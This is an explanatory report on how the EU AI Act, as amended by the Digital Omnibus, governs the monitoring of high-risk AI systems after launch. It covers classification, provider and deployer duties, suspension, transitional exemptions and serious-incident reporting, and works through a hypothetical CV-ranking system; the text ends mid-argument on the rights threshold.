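# Ethical monitoring of high-risk AI systems after launch

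## High-risk AI, its documented purpose and why use is monitored after launch

Ethical monitoring means continually checking how an organisation uses an AI system after launch, whether that use matches the purpose the system's maker documented, and how it affects people's rights. In the European Union, it centres on "high-risk" AI systems, a legal category that includes software for ranking job applicants, scoring borrowers and helping officials examine asylum claims, as well as some AI in products such as lifts and medical devices. The category comes from the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024 and amended in July 2026 through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

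A high-risk AI system reaches the market based on its maker's documentation, which describes what the system is for, who should use it, how well it works and where it stops working. People are affected, however, by how an employer or a welfare office uses the system day to day. That use may well match the documentation, but the maker finishes the documentation before the first customer uses the system, so even careful documentation cannot record how later customers will use it.

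### Two routes to high-risk status

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways a system can become high-risk. The Commission, the EU's executive, published them for comment in May 2026. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but they are the most detailed official reading of the category so far.

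One way an AI system can qualify as high-risk is under product safety law. It qualifies if it is a safety component of a product covered by a law listed in Annex I of the Act, or is itself such a product, and if that law also requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. One of the European Commission's examples is a lift with an AI system that times the closing of the doors and detects obstacles. The manufacturer may only want the lift to run efficiently, but the system counts as a safety component because a malfunction could injure a passenger. Legislators have since added a similar distinction to the Act. Under the amended text, shown in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or quality control is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

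The other route runs through the use itself. Annex III lists specific uses in eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services and benefits
- law enforcement
- migration
- justice and democratic processes

Hiring is on the list of high-risk uses. One of the European Commission's examples is a tool that compares CVs with a job description and gives recruiters a "top 5". The Commission reasons that recruitment is the main way into the labour market, and that employers have far more information and power than applicants.

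A system on the Annex III list can be exempt from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. In the Commission's view, the exemption covers software that sorts the contents of CVs into a searchable database, but not software that ranks the CVs. A system that profiles people is never exempt. Adding a human reviewer is not enough to take a system out of the category, since the reviewer does not change what the system is for.

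The line between high-risk and other systems is harder to draw in practice than in a guideline. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) interviewed developers, users and experts between summer 2024 and early 2025. Its *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that interviewees discussing the same system sometimes disagreed about whether it was high-risk. The interviews took place before the Commission published its draft guidelines, so some of the confusion may have cleared up since.

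According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in Annex I products from 2 August 2028.

### Who writes the purpose down, and where

The Act divides responsibility between two main parties. The provider is the person or body that develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority, such as an employer, a school or a benefits office. One organisation can be both, as when a public agency builds a tool for its own caseworkers.

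The provider decides what the system is for. In the amended Act that Osborne Clarke reproduces, the "intended purpose" is the use the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions of use. Three kinds of material fix it:

- the instructions for use, which tell the deployer what the system is for and how to use it properly
- promotional and sales materials and statements
- the technical documentation, the file in which the provider shows authorities that the system meets the law's requirements

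Sales material counts towards a system's documented purpose, as does the engineering file, so a provider cannot describe a modest tool in the file and a far more ambitious one in the brochure. For systems with several possible uses, the European Commission says that a clause in the terms of service ruling out high-risk uses will not help a provider whose examples and marketing promote those uses. Limits on use should be clear, concrete and consistent across all the materials. This also helps monitoring, since nobody can check real use against a purpose that changes from one document to the next.

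An intended purpose includes the context and conditions of use, so it is narrower than a product category such as "ranking job applicants". One intended purpose in that category is "ranking applicants for junior office jobs, with a recruiter reviewing every rejection". A deployer can depart from it, for example, by ranking applicants for senior jobs or by leaving some rejections unreviewed.

The Act calls some of these departures "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which means use outside the intended purpose that may result from human behaviour, or from interaction with other systems, that the provider could have expected. The definition does not require bad intent. For example, a manager trying to save a colleague some time might run applications for a senior post through a tool meant for junior ones because the menu offers that vacancy. Misuse can also result from interaction with other systems.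 The employer's mail software, for instance, might send a rejection to everyone below a certain rank before a recruiter has looked at the applications.

Off-purpose use is a wider idea that covers any actual use departing from the intended purpose, including uses no provider could have foreseen, whether or not the system's accuracy has changed. Some of it will be harmless, and some may help people, but in every case the provider wrote its tests and warnings for a different situation.

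Legislators allowed for part of this. Under the Act's rules on risk management, a provider must analyse the risks of the system's intended use and estimate those that may emerge under foreseeable misuse. It must then evaluate any other risks that appear in data gathered after launch, which would be unnecessary if analysis before launch could find every risk.

### The rights at stake

The rights in question come from the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. Any of them can matter, depending on the system and where it operates, but five groups come up most often:

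- Non-discrimination (Article 21): a ranking tool could place women or disabled candidates low on the list, a danger the European Commission raises in its own hiring example.
- Privacy and data protection (Articles 7 and 8): a background-check tool merges an applicant's social network history and credit data into a single risk score.
- Effective remedy (Article 47): a system flags someone's report to the police as probably false, and the person cannot challenge the flag because nobody has told them the system exists.
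- Good administration (Article 41): a benefits office refuses a claim and cannot give proper reasons, because its staff cannot explain the output they relied on.
- Workers' rights to information and consultation (Article 27): an employer introduces a system without telling staff about it or explaining how it works.

People who build and use these systems tend to consider fewer rights. Those FRA interviewed mostly raised privacy, data protection and sometimes discrimination. Nobody in the employment group mentioned the freedom to choose an occupation and engage in work (Article 15), even though it is relevant to hiring. FRA also notes that providers and deployers can assess a risk to a right, but only a court can decide whether someone has violated it. Monitoring can therefore produce at most a well-founded warning of a possible violation.

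### Three things to watch

Once a system is running, a monitoring team can track its technical performance, whether its use matches its documentation, or its effects on people. Technical performance includes accuracy and reliability, and a change in these over time from their levels in testing is called drift. Checking use against the documentation covers who uses the system, on whom, for which decisions and with what human checks. Effects include what happens to the people the system is used on and whether they can find out about a decision and contest it.

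A system that works well and stays within its instructions can still treat people improperly. Performance, adherence to instructions and treatment of people need to be considered separately, because any one of them can go wrong while the other two look fine.

Suppose a sensor on the lift doors slowly degrades and the AI system misses more obstacles than it did in testing. The building's owner is using the lift as the manufacturer described, and nobody has been hurt, perhaps because passengers have stepped back quickly. Neither a check on use nor a search for injuries would find the problem. Only the performance data would show it before the first accident.

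A system can also stop conforming without anyone noticing. Among the systems FRA studied are tools that assess young children's reading. A provider might document such a tool as a way for teachers to choose practice texts, and a school might then use the scores to sort pupils into classes. The scores would be as accurate as before, and no child would visibly lose out, at least in the first term. But scores good enough for choosing practice texts may not be good enough for assigning children to classes, and nobody would have tested whether they are. An expert who spoke to FRA had a similar concern, that the data might lead to children being labelled as slow or poor readers.

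Accuracy figures are little help once a deployer uses a system for a purpose other than the intended one. The Act defines performance as a system's ability "to achieve its intended purpose", so a steady accuracy figure on the provider's dashboard does not show how well the system works for the new purpose.

The harder case is a system that causes harm even though it works as tested and is used as documented. One person in the employment field told FRA that men are more often recommended transport jobs and women healthcare jobs, in line with the current imbalance in those sectors. A recommender that learns this pattern from past hires can score well when its developers test it against past hires, and it can repeat the pattern even when its user follows the instructions.

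A team that monitors only error rates would miss a problem described in FRA's asylum interviews. Two deployers used an AI system to search for information about applicants' countries of origin, and both said that applicants do not learn of its use. One added that an appeal therefore cannot address the AI as such, only whether officials overlooked relevant sources. Even without AI, according to the same interviews, applicants do not learn how officials select their sources, so the software did not create the secrecy. But improving the search engine would not remove it.

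The three can overlap. A school told FRA that its reading tool may underrate children who speak another language at home, because they do not know certain words or references. That is both a technical failure and a possible case of discrimination. A performance check may miss it unless someone breaks the results down by group, because an average over all pupils could hide it completely.

None of the providers or deployers FRA interviewed assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They concentrated on data protection, technical matters and legal or business risk, though some also looked for bias. The interviews took place before any high-risk duty applied, so the findings are a baseline rather than evidence of lawbreaking. They suggest that, without such duties, most organisations would monitor the system itself more closely than its effects on people.

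### A CV-ranking system for junior office jobs

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a software company sells an employer a system that ranks CVs. The instructions for use, sales brochure and technical documentation all give its purpose as ranking applicants for junior office jobs. They also require a recruiter to review every rejection. The employer uses the system to process 2,200 applications a quarter, or about 170 a week.

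The software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer. The system is high-risk under Annex III because its rankings are a main input into decisions about who gets a job, and it remains high-risk even with a recruiter's review. The intended purpose includes that review and the kind of job, so the employer uses the system outside its intended purpose if it ranks candidates for other kinds of work or sends rejections without the recruiter's review.

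The review is the harder of the two limits to verify. The European Commission notes that, with background-check tools, human review can be a formal part of hiring while the system's output heavily influences who advances. The software company cannot tell from its rankings whether a recruiter opened each rejected CV or read it with an open mind, and the employer holds the evidence for that.

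## What EU law requires providers and deployers to monitor

In the CV example, the software company knows how the ranking system works, while the employer sees how recruiters use it. The AI Act therefore divides monitoring between them. The provider analyses the risks, writes the technical documentation and the instructions for use, and builds automatic logging into the system. The deployer follows the instructions, monitors the system in use and reports problems. The provider uses those reports, along with other data, to update its risk analysis and, if necessary, the system.

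A provider anywhere in the world has these duties if it puts a high-risk system on the EU market. A deployer outside the EU has them if someone uses the system's output in the EU, so a New York recruitment agency that uses such a system to rank applicants for a Paris office would have the same duties as an agency in Paris. The Act does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

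### What the provider prepares before launch

The provider's work begins with risk management under Article 9, which the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page describes as a continuous process throughout the system's lifecycle. The provider must analyse the risks of intended use and foreseeable misuse and take measures against them. It should remove a risk through design if that is technically feasible, add controls if it is not, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. The remaining risk must be "acceptable", but the Act sets no numerical limit for it.

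Before the system goes on the market, the provider must also test it against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance. The results provide the baseline needed to detect drift after launch.

Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. These can include risks that arise from how the deployer uses the system. For example, if an employer gives one recruiter far too many rejections to review, the software company cannot hire a second recruiter, but it can state in the instructions how many reviews one person can reasonably do in a day.

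The provider records all this in the technical documentation required by Article 11. It must complete the file before launch, keep it up to date afterwards, and include at least the contents listed in Annex IV. Small and medium-sized companies, and the somewhat larger firms that EU law calls small mid-caps, can use a simplified form. In the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, the provider must keep the file available to national authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market.

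Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs have to capture events that help people do three things:

- spot risks and substantial changes to the system
- carry out the provider's monitoring after launch
- carry out the deployer's own monitoring

The Act prescribes the minimum contents of a log only for remote biometric identification, such as software that searches for a face in camera footage. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. The Act has no such list for CV-ranking systems, so their providers must decide which events are relevant to log. For example, a log that records every ranking but not the vacancy would not help anyone discover that an employer was ranking candidates for senior jobs.

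Article 13 requires providers to give deployers instructions for use. These must state the system's intended purpose, the accuracy the deployer can expect and the circumstances that could reduce it. They must also describe any known or foreseeable circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, that could create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Where appropriate, they must give the system's performance for particular groups of people. They must also explain the human oversight measures and, where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs.

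Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider can build in controls, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The people in charge of oversight must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, override an output and stop the system. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. For remote biometric identification, two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum authorities if applying it would be disproportionate.

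Outside biometrics, Article 14 does not require a record of each human review. The instructions for use will describe the expected review, but any evidence that it took place depends on what the provider chose to log and what the deployer writes down.

Finally, Article 17 requires the provider to have a quality management system, which is a set of written policies and procedures for complying with the Act. These must cover monitoring after launch and the reporting of serious incidents, and state which managers and staff are responsible for each task. An authority investigating a missed warning could use them to find out who should have acted on it.

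### What the deployer watches

Article 26 sets out the deployer's main duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a deployer must take technical and organisational measures to ensure that it uses the system in line with the instructions. It must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it controls the input data, it must ensure that the data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose.

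A deployer must also monitor the system's operation "on the basis of the instructions for use" and, where relevant, inform the provider. The instructions therefore largely determine what the deployer looks for. If the instructions for a CV-ranking system explain how to spot a fall in accuracy but not how to compare results for men and women, an employer could follow them carefully and still miss a difference between the two groups.

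Deployers must keep the automatic logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 19 sets the same minimum for logs under the provider's control, which matters for online services where the provider runs the software and stores its records. For the employer in the CV example, six months of logs would cover about 4,400 applications. If a candidate first suspects discrimination eight months after a rejection, the record of their ranking may no longer exist, even if the technical documentation does.

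Some of a deployer's duties concern the people affected:

- Employers must tell workers' representatives and the affected workers before they use a high-risk system at the workplace.
- Deployers of Annex III systems must tell people when they use the system to make decisions about them or to help make those decisions.
- Public authorities must register their use, and may not use a system that is missing from the EU database of high-risk systems.

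These notices also support monitoring. An applicant who knows that software ranked their CV can ask about the ranking or complain about it, and a complaint may reveal a problem that doesn't appear in the employer's figures. Article 27 also requires certain deployers to assess the likely effects on people's rights before they first use a system.

### When a deployer must stop using a system

Article 26 requires a deployer to suspend use of a high-risk system if the deployer has reason to consider that using it according to its instructions may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer does not need proof of harm. It must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, without undue delay. Article 26 does not say when the deployer may start using the system again.

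The suspension rule applies to use "in accordance with the instructions". On its wording, it does not cover an employer that uses the CV-ranking system for senior jobs, contrary to the instructions, and notices that the rankings look unfair.

The employer must still end the senior-job rankings, even if they seem perfectly fair, because its general duty under Article 26 is to ensure that it follows the instructions. An employer that discovers a danger in normal use must tell the authority, but if the danger arises in its own off-purpose use, it has no equally explicit duty to do so and needs to tell the provider only "where relevant".

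A sensible reason for treating the two cases differently is that a danger in normal use probably affects every customer, while a danger in off-purpose use may concern only the customer who ignored the instructions. But many customers may ignore the same instruction for the same reason, for example because reviewing rejections takes too long. The provider and the authority would then need to know about the danger just as much as if it arose in normal use.

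A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities, regardless of how it was using the system. If it cannot reach the provider, it takes over the provider's reporting duties under Article 73. According to the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, which summarises the Commission's draft guidance, a provider counts as unreachable after 24 hours without an answer. In some cases, a deployer that changes what a system is for becomes its provider under Article 25, with all of a provider's duties.

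### What the provider does with the information

Article 72 covers the provider's monitoring after launch, which the Act calls post-market monitoring. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 72* page requires the provider to "actively and systematically" collect, document and analyse relevant data on how the system performs. The provider therefore has to seek out information rather than just wait for complaints, and do so in an organised way that lets it compare one period with another.

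The duty lasts for the system's whole lifetime, so the provider must keep monitoring a version that is still in use even after it stops selling that version or releases a newer one. The instructions must state the system's expected lifetime, so a deployer can tell roughly how long the provider expects to support and monitor it.

Providers can get monitoring data from deployers or from other sources, which could include logs they hold, complaints and their own tests. Article 72 refers to data that deployers "may" provide, and Article 26 requires deployers to inform providers only where relevant. Neither article gives providers a general right to deployers' records. A provider that needs to know how often recruiters overturn its system's rankings would be wise to ask for those figures in the sales contract.

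The data must allow the provider to evaluate whether the system still complies with the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act, which include risk management, logging, instructions, human oversight and accuracy. The deployer's duties are in Section 3, so Article 72 does not directly require a provider to check whether its customers follow the instructions. It does so indirectly, because the provider must keep its analysis of foreseeable misuse up to date. If the data showed that half of all customers skipped the review of rejections, the provider could hardly keep treating that misuse as unlikely.

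Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. An employer might use one AI system to summarise CVs and another to rank the summaries. If the summaries leave out part-time work, the ranking system may score an experienced applicant as a beginner, even though it works as it did in testing. This part of Article 72 covers only other AI systems, so ordinary mail software that sends out rejections falls under the analysis of foreseeable misuse instead.

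The monitoring must be proportionate to the nature of the AI technology and the risks of the system, not to the size of the company. Size affects how a provider implements its quality management system under Article 17, but even a small provider must keep the rigour needed to comply with the Act. A start-up with ten employees may therefore have simpler procedures than a multinational, but it cannot monitor a risky hiring system lightly just because it is small.

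The provider must base its monitoring on a written plan, which forms part of the technical documentation. It must therefore write the plan before launch, keep it up to date and produce it if an authority asks. Article 72 does not list the plan's contents. The Commission must publish guidance and a template by 2 September 2027, and the Digital Omnibus made the template voluntary. If certain EU product safety laws already require a monitoring plan for the product, the provider can add the AI elements to that plan, as long as the result gives equivalent protection.

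Once the provider has analysed the data, Article 9 requires it to evaluate any new risks that the data suggests. The drafting is slightly untidy, because one paragraph requires measures against risks identified in intended use without mentioning risks found through monitoring. However, a later paragraph requires the provider to eliminate or reduce the risks identified and evaluated at every step, as far as technically feasible. Read together, the two paragraphs make it hard for a provider to justify recording a risk found after launch without acting on it.

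Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system does not comply with the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. If the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the causes, with the deployer that reported the problem if there is one. It must then tell the authorities what is wrong and what it has done about it.

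### Once round with the CV-ranking system

Before launch, the software company identifies two likely problems in its risk analysis. The system might rank some groups lower for reasons unrelated to the job, and busy employers might skip the review of rejected applicants. The company tests for unequal rankings and puts the review requirement in the instructions. It also sets the system to log each ranking with the vacancy, the software version and whether a recruiter opened the CV. Under its monitoring plan, it asks every customer for summary figures once a quarter.

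The employer trains its recruiters, keeps the logs and tells applicants that it uses the system. In the second quarter, the recruiters notice that people returning from a career break keep appearing near the bottom of the list, even when their qualifications match those of people near the top. Women take more career breaks than men, so the pattern could amount to discrimination even though the employer has followed the instructions throughout.

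That is enough for the suspension rule to apply. The employer stops using the rankings and informs the software company and the market surveillance authority. Its recruiters go back to sorting about 170 applications a week by hand.

The company investigates with the employer's help and finds that the system treats a gap in employment as a lack of experience. Figures from other customers show the same pattern. The company corrects the system, repeats its tests and revises the risk analysis, the technical documentation and the instructions. It tells the authority what went wrong and informs its other customers, who have been using the same faulty version.

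Each of these steps leaves a record, but the process started because recruiters read the rejected CVs. If they had skipped that review, the hundreds of unopened CVs in the logs would have shown that the employer was ignoring the instructions, but not that the system was disadvantaging people with career breaks. To find that out, the company would have needed its own test for career breaks, which it had not thought of before launch.

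### Exceptions for police, banks and some products

Articles 26 and 72 both exempt sensitive operational data held by law enforcement authorities. Data falls under this exemption if it concerns preventing, detecting, investigating or prosecuting crimes and its disclosure could jeopardise criminal proceedings. The authorities do not have to pass this data to the provider, and the provider does not have to collect it.

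The exception covers only the sensitive data, so a police force must still follow the instructions, arrange human oversight and monitor the system. When it uses biometric identification on recorded material, such as matching a face in old camera footage, it must also document each use in the police file and send annual reports, without the sensitive data, to the market surveillance and data protection authorities. The provider may still never hear about the cases it could learn most from. For example, if a false match leads detectives to pursue the wrong person, the police may be able to withhold the details.

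The AI Act treats financial institutions differently because EU financial law already regulates their internal governance. A bank that uses a high-risk system fulfils its monitoring duty under Article 26 by complying with the governance rules in financial services law. It keeps the system's logs as part of the records that law requires. As worded, this rule depends on who the deployer is rather than what the system does, so it would cover a bank's hiring software as well as its credit scoring.

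The Act is stricter with banks that are providers than with banks that are deployers. Financial rules replace a bank's monitoring duty as a deployer. For a provider, compliance with financial governance rules satisfies most of Article 17, but not the parts on risk management, post-market monitoring and incident reporting. A bank that develops its own system for credit scoring or another use in the "essential services" area of Annex III must therefore carry out post-market monitoring, but it can build this into its existing procedures if they give equivalent protection.

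Most of the Act's high-risk rules, including Article 72, do not apply directly to products covered by the laws in Section B of Annex I. The Digital Omnibus moved machinery into that section. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) now requires the Commission to add matching requirements to the EU's machinery law, including on logs, post-market monitoring and incident reporting. These should apply by 2 August 2028.

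For products in Section A, the Commission can limit the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 of the Act where product law already gives equivalent or higher protection. This power does not cover the deployer's duties in Article 26 or post-market monitoring in Article 72.

### When the duties start

Legislators postponed the high-risk rules because the technical standards and national authorities needed to apply them were not ready in time. The main dates appear in FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), published by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank:

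| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The Act begins to apply in general |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidance on monitoring plans |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules apply to Annex III systems, such as hiring tools |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules apply to AI in Annex I products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older systems intended for public authorities |
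| 31 December 2030 | Deadline for older AI components of certain large EU databases |

If the Commission waits until its deadline to issue the guidance, providers of Annex III systems will get it three months before they must finish their monitoring plans.

The amended Article 113, as reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, postpones Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which contain the definition of high-risk systems and most of the duties described above, including Article 26. It does not postpone Chapter IX, which contains Articles 72 and 73 on post-market monitoring and serious incidents. Read literally, those two articles have applied since 2 August 2026, even though the definition of high-risk systems is postponed.

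In December 2025, when the change was still a proposal, the Commission explained its view in a presentation to national officials, circulated as the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII* (2025). It argued that no AI system counts as high-risk until Article 6, which defines the category, applies. Duties elsewhere in the Act may already formally apply, but they have no practical effect because nobody is yet subject to them. The Commission's example was Article 86, on people's right to an explanation of certain decisions, but the same reasoning extends to Articles 72 and 73.

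The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert reaches a different conclusion. Its *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* lists both articles as applicable since 2 August 2026 to providers of AI in Annex I, Section A products, and describes the Digital Omnibus as bringing those duties forward. The original Act delayed the Annex I category and all its obligations, while the amended version delays only the three sections of Chapter III.

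Other guides differ in how they present the dates. On artificialintelligenceact.eu, the unofficial online edition of the Act, *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for incident reporting, while *Article 26* gives the later dates for deployers' duties. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, describes the legal framework for high-risk systems as postponed to 2027 or 2028, without singling out any monitoring duty. *Digital Omnibus AI*, from the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, advises readers to check the date of each duty and not to assume a blanket postponement.

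The Commission's reading is more convincing, because Article 72 requires providers to check whether a high-risk system still meets the requirements in Section 2, and for now no system is legally high-risk and there are no requirements to check against. The monitoring plan must also be part of technical documentation that no provider has to write yet. Still, the Commission was commenting on a draft, its view does not bind the courts, and legislators could have avoided the doubt by adding two article numbers to the list.

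### Systems already on the market

Many high-risk systems will already be in use when the rules start, and Article 111(2) exempts most of them. In the consolidated wording in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the Act applies to operators of these systems only if the systems undergo "significant changes in their designs" after the rules start, which is on 2 December 2027 for hiring software.

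The exemption covers a type and model of system, not just the copies already sold. According to the Official Journal of the European Union, a provider that lawfully put one unit on the market before the date can keep selling the same model without additional obligations, as long as the design stays the same. If the software company sells its CV-ranking system to a first customer in November 2027, another employer could buy the unchanged product in 2029, and neither company would have the Act's high-risk duties.

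The exemption applies to "operators", which includes deployers as well as providers. The employer that buys the older system would therefore have no duty under Article 26 to monitor it, keep its logs or suspend it. Data protection and anti-discrimination law would still apply, but what information the provider and deployer shared would depend on their contract and goodwill.

The exemption may be short-lived for software that changes often, depending on which updates count as significant. A company that wants to keep it also has a reason to put off improvements, including ones that would make the system fairer. The test concerns the system's design, not how a customer uses it. If an employer starts using an older system for senior jobs instead of junior ones, the risks may change considerably without any change to the design.

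Providers and deployers of older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design never changes. AI components of the large EU databases listed in Annex X must comply by 31 December 2030 if they were in service before 2 August 2027. Older systems in private companies have no such deadline, so a private employer could keep using an unchanged CV-ranking system indefinitely without any monitoring duty under the Act.

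## Reporting serious incidents to the authorities

Providers share most of what they learn from monitoring only with their customers, but Article 73 of the AI Act requires them to report a "serious incident" to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. If the Commission's start dates are right, this duty will apply to providers of hiring tools from 2 December 2027.

The Act gave the Commission until 2 August 2025 to publish guidance on the duty. The Commission released only a draft, almost two months late, on a consultation page titled *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), and took comments until 7 November 2025. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026, and the Commission planned to finish one during 2026, according to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear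 guidelines*. The Commission does not appear to have published a final version by early December 2026.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* is therefore still the most complete official interpretation of the duty. It does not bind the courts, and it is unfinished. Several lists of examples end in a bracketed ellipsis, and a sentence about when providers should contact outside assessment bodies ends at a colon, with nothing after it.

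### Four kinds of harm

The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that are intended to protect fundamental rights
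- serious harm to property or the environment

The Act does not define "incident" on its own. The European Commission's examples of incidents or malfunctions include misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour. A system also malfunctions if it falls short of the performance stated in its technical documentation. A system that is 85% accurate has therefore malfunctioned if its provider documented 95% accuracy, but may not have if the provider documented 80%.

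A malfunction must be reported under Article 73 only if it leads to one of the four harms. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose definitions the Commission tries to follow, uses the term "AI hazard" for an event that could cause harm but has not. If lift doors close on a passenger who pulls free unhurt, Article 73 does not require a report, though the manufacturer may still have to correct the fault and inform the authority under Article 20.

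The draft gives fairly concrete thresholds for three of the four harms. Serious harm to health includes any condition that puts a person in hospital and a temporary loss of a bodily function. Damage to property is serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its purpose, and the damage should also exceed 5% of the purchase price. A disruption of infrastructure is irreversible if, for example, it destroys records that nobody can reconstruct or disables a substation that would take years to replace. A power cut that engineers fix after a day would probably not qualify, unless it killed or seriously harmed someone.

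Under the draft, an incident counts as a cause if the harm would probably not have occurred without it. The cause can be indirect, so a human decision between the system's output and the harm does not release the provider from reporting. In one of the Commission's examples, an AI system misreads a medical image, a doctor relies on that reading and the patient receives the wrong treatment. In another, a recruitment system discards well-qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, and the employer considers only the remaining applications.

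### When the provider has to report

The provider must report immediately once it has established that the system caused the incident, or that there is a reasonable likelihood that it did. It cannot put off reporting by investigating at length, because Article 73 also sets a latest date, which depends on the kind of incident:

| Incident | Latest report after awareness |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
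| Widespread infringement | 2 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

After a death, a suspicion that the system caused it is enough to trigger the duty to report immediately. For incidents under the general 15-day deadline, the provider must also consider how severe the incident is, so it should not treat the fifteenth day as the normal reporting date for a grave case.

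A "widespread infringement" is a breach of EU law that harms, or is likely to harm, the collective interests of people in several countries. One example is a company using the same unlawful practice in at least three member states at once. The European Commission would apply the two-day limit only if the infringement is also a serious incident.

When a provider "becomes aware" is less clear than how many days it has to report. The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu counts from the awareness of the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer". This could mean that a deployer's discovery starts the provider's 15 days before the provider knows of the incident. A more natural reading is that the deployer's awareness matters when the deployer has to file the report itself because it cannot reach the provider. The draft mostly counts from the provider's awareness but does not explain what awareness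 requires, such as whether an unconfirmed complaint in a support inbox is enough.

The draft gives deployers 24 hours to tell the provider about a serious incident. In its *Consultation Response* (2025), the Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME) objected on behalf of banks and other financial firms, pointing out that providers get 15 days. The difference is easier to defend than AFME suggests, because the deployer only has to pass on what it has found, while the provider may have to trace the cause. But the deployer must first decide whether the incident counts as serious. For a possible rights breach, this is a legal judgement that a small employer may struggle to make in a day.

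AFME also proposed that deployers should not have to report an incident if the provider reports it. That would spare authorities some duplicate reports but remove a safeguard, since a deployer's report can alert an authority to an incident that the provider plays down or reports late.

If the provider does not have all the facts, it can submit an incomplete first report and complete it later. Article 73 sets no deadline for the complete report, so an authority could receive the first report on time and then wait months to learn the cause of the incident, unless it uses its own powers to press for an answer.

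### Investigating without destroying the evidence

After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must also cooperate with the authority and, under the draft, should respond within 24 hours.

The provider must inform the authority before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The European Commission interprets alteration broadly, so a software update, a changed setting, an overwritten training dataset or an edited log file could all count.

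This matters more for software than for a lift, where investigators can usually still examine the broken part. A provider that corrects an online ranking system may replace the only running copy of the faulty version. It may then be impossible to reproduce the rankings that harmed people.

AFME replied that updates and configuration changes are a normal part of dealing with an incident, and asked the Commission to restrict only changes that "may significantly affect" an investigation. The concern is reasonable if a fault is still hurting people. However, Article 73 requires the provider only to inform the authority before making the change, not to wait for permission. A provider can notify the authority, save a copy of the faulty version with its logs, and install the fix the same day.

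The authority must take appropriate measures under the EU's general market surveillance law within seven days of receiving the provider's notification. These measures can include withdrawing or recalling a product. The authority must notify the Commission of every serious incident immediately, whether or not it has acted. It must also inform the national bodies that protect fundamental rights if the incident concerns those rights.

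### One refused loan or a large-scale pattern

The word "serious" appears in the parts of the definition on health, infrastructure, property and the environment, but not in the part on fundamental rights. Taken literally, the definition makes any breach of an EU law protecting fundamental rights reportable if an AI incident or malfunction led to it.

The European Commission rejects the literal reading. It reasons that Article 73 applies only to serious incidents, so the part on rights should be read narrowly and only breaches that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale" should be reportable. Its examples are a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender, a credit system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods, and a biometric system that frequently misidentifies people of different ethnic backgrounds.

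The Commission reasons that authorities would otherwise receive a flow of reports that they don't need to act on or even know about. This is a real danger because data protection is a fundamental right, so on the literal reading a minor data protection lapse caused by a malfunctioning AI system could be a serious incident. The authority would then have to take measures within seven days and notify the Commission, just as it would after a death, and its officials would have less time for grave incidents.

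But the large-scale test fits badly with the rest of the draft. In its section on causation, the Commission illustrates how a system can indirectly cause one of the serious harms in the definition with a credit scoring system that wrongly flags one person as unreliable, after which a lender refuses the loan. The refusal affects only that person, and it can only be a breach of rights, since it involves no death, disruption of infrastructure or damage to property.

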